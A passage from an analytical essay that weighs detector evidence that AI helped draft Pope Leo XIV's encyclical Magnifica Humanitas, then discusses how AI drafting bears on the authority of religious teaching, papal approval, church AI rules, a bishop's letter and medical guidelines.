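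Zhang tried to rule out the pope's own taste as the source of "genuinely" by checking a chapter of the pope's 1987 doctoral thesis, where the word does not occur. But Zhang also argues that popes do little of the drafting themselves. If so, neither the thesis nor the pope's speeches are evidence of how the drafters normally write, which also weakens Source Library's use of the speeches to explain the dashes.

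His third clue, groups of three parallel phrases, was weak evidence. They were more frequent than in the earlier encyclicals he compared, but their frequency also varied widely among earlier popes, and preachers have always liked them.

### A second detector

Source Library also ran Binoculars on every numbered paragraph of *Magnifica Humanitas* and of *Dilexit Nos*. It then calculated the probability that a random paragraph from the first would score as more machine-like than a random paragraph from the second. If the two texts were equally machine-like, the probability would be 0.50. It was 0.51 in English and 0.55 in Italian, and chance could explain either difference.

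The result is less reassuring than it looks because the detector was weak. Source Library used a pair of small models, with about half a billion parameters each, instead of the large pair the method's developers had tested. To check the detector, it had Claude write sixteen paragraphs in the style of an encyclical. The detector rated a Claude paragraph as more machine-like than one from *Magnifica Humanitas* only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing.

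If Claude had written a tenth of the encyclical's paragraphs and the rest were as human as *Dilexit Nos*, the expected figure would be 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.67, or about 0.52. If Claude had written a quarter, it would be about 0.54. With roughly 200 paragraphs in each text, chance alone can move the figure by about 0.05 either way, so a result of 0.51 is consistent with Claude having written none of the paragraphs, a tenth of them or a quarter. The result is decent evidence that Claude did not write nearly all of the encyclical, but Zhang had not claimed that it did.

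Source Library also compared the texts' average scores, where lower means more machine-like. Claude's paragraphs scored 0.947, *Magnifica Humanitas* 0.975, *Dilexit Nos* 0.979 and Leo's speeches 0.987. It concluded that *Magnifica Humanitas* was only 12% of the way from human to Claude, with *Dilexit Nos* as the human end of the scale. Measured from Leo's speeches, the figure would be 30%, though speeches are a different kind of text.

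The two detectors seem to disagree even about which passages look machine-written. Binoculars gave its most machine-like scores to paragraphs consisting mostly of quotations from earlier popes and councils, and rated the vivid passages about the Tower of Babel among the most human. Pangram flagged paragraphs 7 and 8 most strongly, and the line Zhang quotes from them describes the builders of Babel as having "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". If both detectors were measuring AI authorship well, they would not differ so much over passages like this. Pangram has done better in tests than a small version of Binoculars probably would, so its results deserve more weight. But Source Library never ran Pangram, so it did not test the flags that started the dispute.

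### Was it the translators?

An innocent explanation is that people wrote the encyclical in one language and the Vatican used AI to translate it. To test this, Zhang asked Claude and ChatGPT whether the features he had noticed in the English version were also in the Italian, and both answered yes. He ran the Italian version through Pangram, which flagged everything it had flagged in English and more. He also had three models translate an Italian excerpt from *Fratelli Tutti* into English, and Pangram rated all three translations as fully human.

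The last test is the most useful because it addresses whether AI translation triggers Pangram at all. However, it used only one excerpt from a well-known text, and Pangram may have been trained on the published translation. The Italian result shows that the English translators alone were not responsible, but it is less useful if the Italian was also a translation. The Vatican released the encyclical in eight languages without the traditional Latin version, and rules in force since the start of 2026 let officials draft such documents in any language. If a model translated a Spanish or English draft into Italian, it could have left traces there too. Zhang considers a translation error very unlikely but does not rule it out.

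In the LessWrong discussion, he also made a narrower claim than the title of his post suggests. He said the title was a joke about a Jorge Luis Borges story. He believes that people wrote most of the substance, the arguments and the theology, but that AI did much more to the wording than fix typos. Another commenter thought it more likely that a drafter had asked Claude for feedback and adopted too many of its phrases than that Claude had drafted the passages.

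### Denials and a certificate for another book

According to PBS's *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers*, the most widely shared denial came from Christopher Hale, who writes the newsletter "Letters from Leo". He called the claim "100% false" and said the first drafts were written in pen on paper. Some people online then cited him as an editor of the encyclical, though he has not been shown to be one. Zhang replied that AI could have been used to change a later draft even if the first was handwritten, and that The Atlantic and the fact-checking site Snopes had asked Hale for evidence and received none.

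The Vatican had not commented publicly by late May, according to Ground News' *Social Media Reacts To Pope Leo’s AI Encyclical With ‘Dune’ Memes*. The pope's own remarks are the closest thing to an official account. In the US bishops' conference's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, he describes writing the encyclical after listening to scientists, engineers, parents and others, but this does not explain how his staff produced the text.

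Some coverage in July gave the impression that a detector had cleared the encyclical, but the certificate covers *Maps of Hope*, a collection of the pope's earlier speeches, homilies and other writings that the Australian Catholic University compiled with help from a Vatican department. *Le Vatican utilise un détecteur d’IA pour prouver que l’encyclique anti-IA* (Loupia, 2026) has a headline about the Vatican using a detector to prove the encyclical authentic, though the article's opening mentions only "part" of the pope's writings. CathNews (2026) reports that Alan Finkel, a former Australian chief scientist, approached the university and offered to certify the book through his company, Proudly Human. Certification consists of an application, an identity check, a declaration of minimal AI use and a scan with detection software. The company's press release, carried by Quamnet (2026), treats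 the encyclical as a separate work.

If anything, the certificate counts slightly against the defence that detectors flagged the encyclical because of Leo's ordinary style. If that were so, they should have flagged his collected speeches and writings too. But the encyclical probably had other drafters, so the book's clean result is weak evidence about it in either direction.

### What detection can support

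Zhang's evidence is strong enough to justify asking the Vatican about its drafting, but too weak to justify disciplining anyone. Pangram's flags are too numerous to be random, there have been some tests of whether translation explains them, and no one has shown that Pangram often errs on this kind of text. However, its false alarm rate on new religious prose is unknown, and even a correct flag would not show whether a drafter had asked a model to polish a finished paragraph or to supply the argument. Misconduct also requires breaking a rule, and many institutions allow polishing. Detection cannot settle whether AI drafting would matter in a papal text.

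A fake case in a ruling is much better evidence of AI drafting than a detector's flag, because anyone can look the case up and an unusual writing style can't explain it. Judge Sheehan in Quebec could rely on false reference numbers when he found that an arbitrator had used AI. A percentage from commercial detection software would have given the arbitrator nothing he could examine or rebut. A judge who wrote her own opinion but whose style resembles a model's could clear herself of a detector's flag only if she had kept her drafts.

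Courts could still use detectors to decide which rulings to ask about. If judges had to complete a confidential form about AI use for every ruling, an administrator could run a detector over the rulings marked "none". For each one flagged, the administrator would ask what tools the judge and her staff had used on the flagged passage and whether an earlier version existed. The administrator would know that if AI drafting is rare, half or more of the judges questioned may have told the truth.

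The Vatican could answer the same questions about paragraphs 7 and 8. If the first drafts are on paper, as Hale maintains, someone could check whether they contain the line about a single language, a single technology and a single direction.

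## Religious teaching and personal authorship

If the Vatican discovered that an official had asked Claude to write paragraphs 7 and 8 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, they would still belong to the encyclical because Leo XIV signed it. Similarly, the provisions that ChatGPT wrote in Porto Alegre became law once the council passed them. But many Catholics would be more troubled than the city's water customers were. Whether they would have good reason depends on how a religious teaching persuades or obliges its readers.

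### Commands, testimony and moral instruction

A command, like a statute, is binding because of the office of the person who issues it. When a pope changes the procedure for annulling marriages, church courts have to follow the new procedure regardless of who drafted it or whether the pope thinks it wise.

Testimony is different, because a speaker offers their own word as a reason to believe something. In his speech in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV recalled the floods that struck northern Peru in 2017, when he worked there, and said he had learned that rebuilding also means repairing bonds and restoring trust. Listeners have reason to take this seriously because he was there. The passage would still be his testimony if an aide wrote it from his recollections, but it would be false if an aide or a model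 had invented the memory, even if the lesson were wise.

Much of an encyclical is moral instruction, which readers can assess for themselves but often accept partly because they trust the teacher to have thought hard about it. In the same speech, Leo objected to algorithms that deny people health care or jobs because of prejudiced data, and anyone can assess that objection without knowing who composed it. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who accepts a moral claim purely on another person's word may believe something true without understanding why it is true. If she is right, good teaching gives reasons that readers can make their own, and who wrote the teaching then matters less than when readers have to defer.

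The Second Vatican Council taught in 1964 that Catholics owe a religious submission of mind and will to the pope's teaching, in line with what he evidently intends, even when he does not claim to be infallible. It told them to look for his intention in the kind of document, how often he repeats a teaching and his manner of speaking. AI drafting could make the last sign unreliable. A theologian judging how firmly Pope Leo condemns a practice will notice whether he wrote "must never" or "should avoid". If a model chose the wording and nobody thought about it, the theologian would mistake the model's habitual phrasing for the pope's decision.

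A teaching therefore needs its teacher's judgement more than a statute needs its legislator's. That doesn't mean the teacher has to write the sentences, and churches have often accepted teaching written by someone else. Augustine, the North African bishop whose rule Leo's religious order follows, wrote that preachers who speak well but cannot compose may memorise and deliver other people's sermons, provided they don't deceive anyone. In 1547 the Church of England issued a book of homilies for its clergy to read aloud. Congregations knew where the words came from, and church leaders had judged the sermons sound.

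### How a papal text is written

A pope typically chooses the subject and asks one or more theologians for a draft. Vatican offices, especially the one responsible for doctrine, then comment on it, and the pope revises it as much or as little as he likes before signing. The drafters usually stay anonymous.

In 1971 the German Jesuit Oswald von Nell-Breuning described how he had drafted almost all of *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pius XI's 1931 encyclical on the economy. The pope had added a few paragraphs about the state-run corporations of Fascist Italy, which caused some of the worst confusion because readers took his mild description of Mussolini's system for approval. In hindsight, Nell-Breuning was troubled that the Vatican had left so much to one man with so little checking.

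In June 1938, Pius XI asked the American Jesuit John LaFarge to draft an encyclical against racism. By LaFarge's account, the pope told him to write what he would say if he were pope. Two other Jesuits, Gustav Gundlach and Gustave Desbuquois, joined him in Paris, and their draft of about 100 pages, *Humani generis unitas*, reached the Vatican in September. Pius XI died the following February, and it is not clear whether he read it. His successor, Pius XII, used parts of the draft in his first encyclical but never issued it, and it remained secret until 1995.

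The draft condemned the persecution of Jews. It also blamed the Jews of Jesus's time for his death and described the Jewish people as blinded by a desire for material gain. None of this became papal teaching, because no pope adopted the text. If Pius XI had signed it after a quick reading, all of it would have been his teaching. Even a close reading might not have caught the prejudice if he shared the drafters' assumptions. A model trained on centuries of Christian writing could reproduce the same prejudices, and a bishop who had grown up with them might not notice. Historians can at least tentatively attribute the first 70 paragraphs of the Jesuits' draft to Gundlach and investigate where his ideas came from.

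Popes can also name their drafters. Benedict XVI had nearly finished a draft encyclical on faith when he resigned in 2013. Francis issued it as *Lumen Fidei* and said in the text that he had "added a few contributions of my own" to Benedict's draft. Nobody seems to consider it less of an encyclical as a result, though it helped that Benedict had been pope himself.

### Approval "in specific form"

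Most Vatican documents come from offices, not from the pope, and canon law, the Church's legal system, gives him two ways to approve them. Ordinary approval lets an office publish a text, but the text remains the office's own. Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 note on AI by two Vatican offices, in this way. An office cannot issue a decree with the force of law on its own authority. If the pope approves a text "in specific form", he makes it his own act, and the document has to state this expressly. John Paul II did so with a 1997 instruction on the work that lay people may do alongside priests, and the instruction revoked local laws and customs that contradicted it.

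The form of papal approval matters most when a decree contains an error. Suppose an office uses a model to draft a decree, and the draft includes a made-up quotation from an early theologian. If the pope gives the decree ordinary approval, the office is responsible for the mistake and can correct it, and a person harmed by the decree may be able to challenge it in the Vatican's highest court. If he approves it in specific form, no church judge may review it without his permission.

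Canon lawyers therefore expect a pope to have examined a text before he approves it in this form. The rule comes close to separating being answerable for a text from having judged it, the two senses in which adopters make a text their own. Ministers have no comparable grades of approval when they sign regulations. The papal formula, however, records only that the pope has adopted the text as his own, and nobody can check how carefully he read it.

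### What churches say about AI in their own writing

In February 2026, Leo XIV answered questions from priests of his diocese and asked them to resist "the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence", according to the transcript in the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026). He said that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without use. The more important reason was that a homily shares the preacher's faith, which AI can never do, and that people want to see the priest's own experience of Christ.

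Leo's point about faith is an argument from testimony, so it counts equally against a priest who downloads another priest's homily. But he was not asking for originality. In the same answer he warned priests against offering their followers themselves, as people do on TikTok, instead of the message of Christ. It is less clear how his advice applies to an encyclical, which many people work on and which is mostly argument.

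The Vatican also has a binding rule on labelling work created with AI, but it does not cover encyclicals. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), in force since January 2025, requires texts, images and music created with AI to carry the letters "IA", the Italian abbreviation for artificial intelligence. It applies to the Governorate, which runs the city state, and to its staff, contractors and courts, so a leaflet the Vatican Museums created with AI would need the label. The decree does not list the Roman Curia, the offices that help the pope govern the Church and write his teaching.

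Even within the city state, the decree does not specify how much help from a model makes the label necessary. Vatican City State's *The Principles behind the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary written two weeks after the decree took effect, mentions that implementing laws were still to come. The decree is clearer about responsibility, making the person who uses AI in an administrative procedure solely responsible for the result. It also limits the state's judges to using AI to organise their work and do legal research, which corresponds to step 2 on the scale of AI assistance.

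Rules on the Curia's use of AI may follow. In May 2026, days before publishing the encyclical, Leo approved an AI commission with members from four Vatican departments and three papal academies. National Catholic Register's *Vatican Sets Up Commission on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the commission's coordinating office is to help members share information on their AI activities, including policies on the use of AI within the Holy See. At the first meeting in June, members discussed guidelines on such use as a possible early step, according to Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026).

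Six months later the commission's coordinator, Cardinal Michael Czerny, said it was only just beginning. InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) reports that he hopes to propose guidelines for the Curia, dioceses and parishes. The Secretariat of State, which prepares many papal documents for publication, takes part only as an observer. That could be a weakness if the commission wants its guidelines to reach the people who draft for the pope.

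Some bishops have set their own rules on AI without waiting for Rome. In August 2026 the archbishop of Aracaju in Brazil issued communications rules for his archdiocese that require any use of AI to be true to a person's appearance, voice and statements, according to Catholic World Report's *Brazil archbishop establishes rules for use of AI in archdiocesan communications* (2026). The requirement most obviously targets fakes such as cloned voices, but the principle would also exclude invented memories from a bishop's letter.

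The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which has nearly 18 million members, has gone further than the Catholic Church in writing down what AI may do in its teaching. Since December 2025 its handbook has told members that AI cannot replace the individual work and spiritual guidance behind inspired talks, lessons, prayers and blessings. AI may help with research, editing and translation, LDS Living reports. Gerrit Gong, a church apostle, has told members that the Holy Ghost must be able to attest to what they share "in our form and in our content", according to the church. This is stricter than the view of Augustine, who accepted preachers using other people's words as long as they were honest.

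The church also promises in its *Church Artificial Intelligence (AI) Usage Guide* to attribute AI-created content when people could otherwise be mistaken about its authenticity, accuracy or authorship. This is a more sensible test than the Vatican's because it depends on whether anyone would be misled. A prayer that readers take for an apostle's own would need a label, but a translated timetable would not. The weakness is that the church decides when readers might be mistaken.

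### A bishop's letter

Suppose a steelworks has closed in a small diocese, and the bishop has spent a month visiting families. His four pages of notes include what people told him, a passage from Isaiah, a plan to open parish halls as job centres, and an admission that the diocese had invested in the company. He gives the notes to an AI model and asks for a two-page letter to be read in every church. He then goes through the draft line by line, cuts a paragraph, changes a dozen words and signs it.

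There is a good case that this letter is his own. The visits, the apology and the plan came from him, and the model only turned them into prose (step 4). He has checked the text more closely than many officials check theirs. Bishops have long had secretaries, and few parishioners would feel cheated to learn that one had helped. If he is writing in his third language, the model's version may convey what he thinks better than one he wrote himself.

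The argument against treating approval as authorship is that approving a sentence is easier than meaning it. Suppose a bishop's notes on one visit read, "Husband won't leave the house. I didn't know what to say to her." The model turns this into "I have carried your grief in my heart." The bishop reads it, finds nothing false in it and moves on. But he would never have written it, and it leaves out the most honest thing in his notes, his admission that he didn't know what to say. Approving the letter line by line won't remind him of that admission, just as a judge editing a finished opinion may not notice that a clause is missing.

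A human secretary could have written the same cliché, but one who had driven him home from that visit might remember what he said in the car and ask why it wasn't in the letter. She might know that one parish already fears losing its church and will take "job centre" as a sign that the church is about to close. She could object if he tried to leave the apology until the last paragraph. A model could raise some of these points if he gave it the history of the parishes and asked for criticism, but it would have only the information he had thought to include.

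The letter never depended on the secretary's faith, because parishioners rely on the bishop's belief and sorrow. A secretary who had quietly stopped believing could still draft it well, and a model is no worse in that respect.

The bishop lacks a colleague who knows the people he is writing to. He could make up for this by showing the draft to a priest from one of the parishes before he signs it. He should also write the sentences about his own visits and feelings, even if they are clumsy, and leave the plan and the practical details to the model. The letter would then be as much his as one a secretary had drafted. None of this would be necessary for a letter announcing the dates of confirmation classes.

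### A medical guideline

Secular bodies also teach. A society of heart specialists that publishes a guideline on blood pressure usually cannot order doctors to follow it. Doctors follow it because they trust the panel to have read the trials and weighed the benefits of treatment against the harms. Sincerity matters much less here than in moral teaching, since the panel does not need to feel strongly about blood pressure. But its members must still understand the subject because, as with moral teaching, people have to defer to them, including family doctors who see thirty patients a day.

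A medical guideline panel's choice of words can matter as much as a pope's. Many panels use GRADE, in which "we recommend" conventionally marks a strong recommendation and "we suggest" a weaker one that depends on the patient. A model that changed "suggest" to "recommend" for variety would turn an option into something close to a standard of care. A panel member who checked only the drug names and doses could miss the change.

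Unlike the bishop's letter, a good guideline sets out its evidence, so other specialists can check whether the trials support the advice. A panel can therefore reasonably let a model draft the background chapters and patient summaries, as long as its members agree on each recommendation and its strength beforehand and compare the final text with what they agreed.

The protection fails where there are no good trials and the panel relies on its own experience. If a guideline includes the sentence "In our experience, older patients tolerate this drug well," readers have only the members' word for it, just as the pope's listeners had only his word for what he learned in Peru. A model can easily produce that sentence for a panel that never discussed the matter. Before publishing it, the chair should be able to name the members who have treated such patients.
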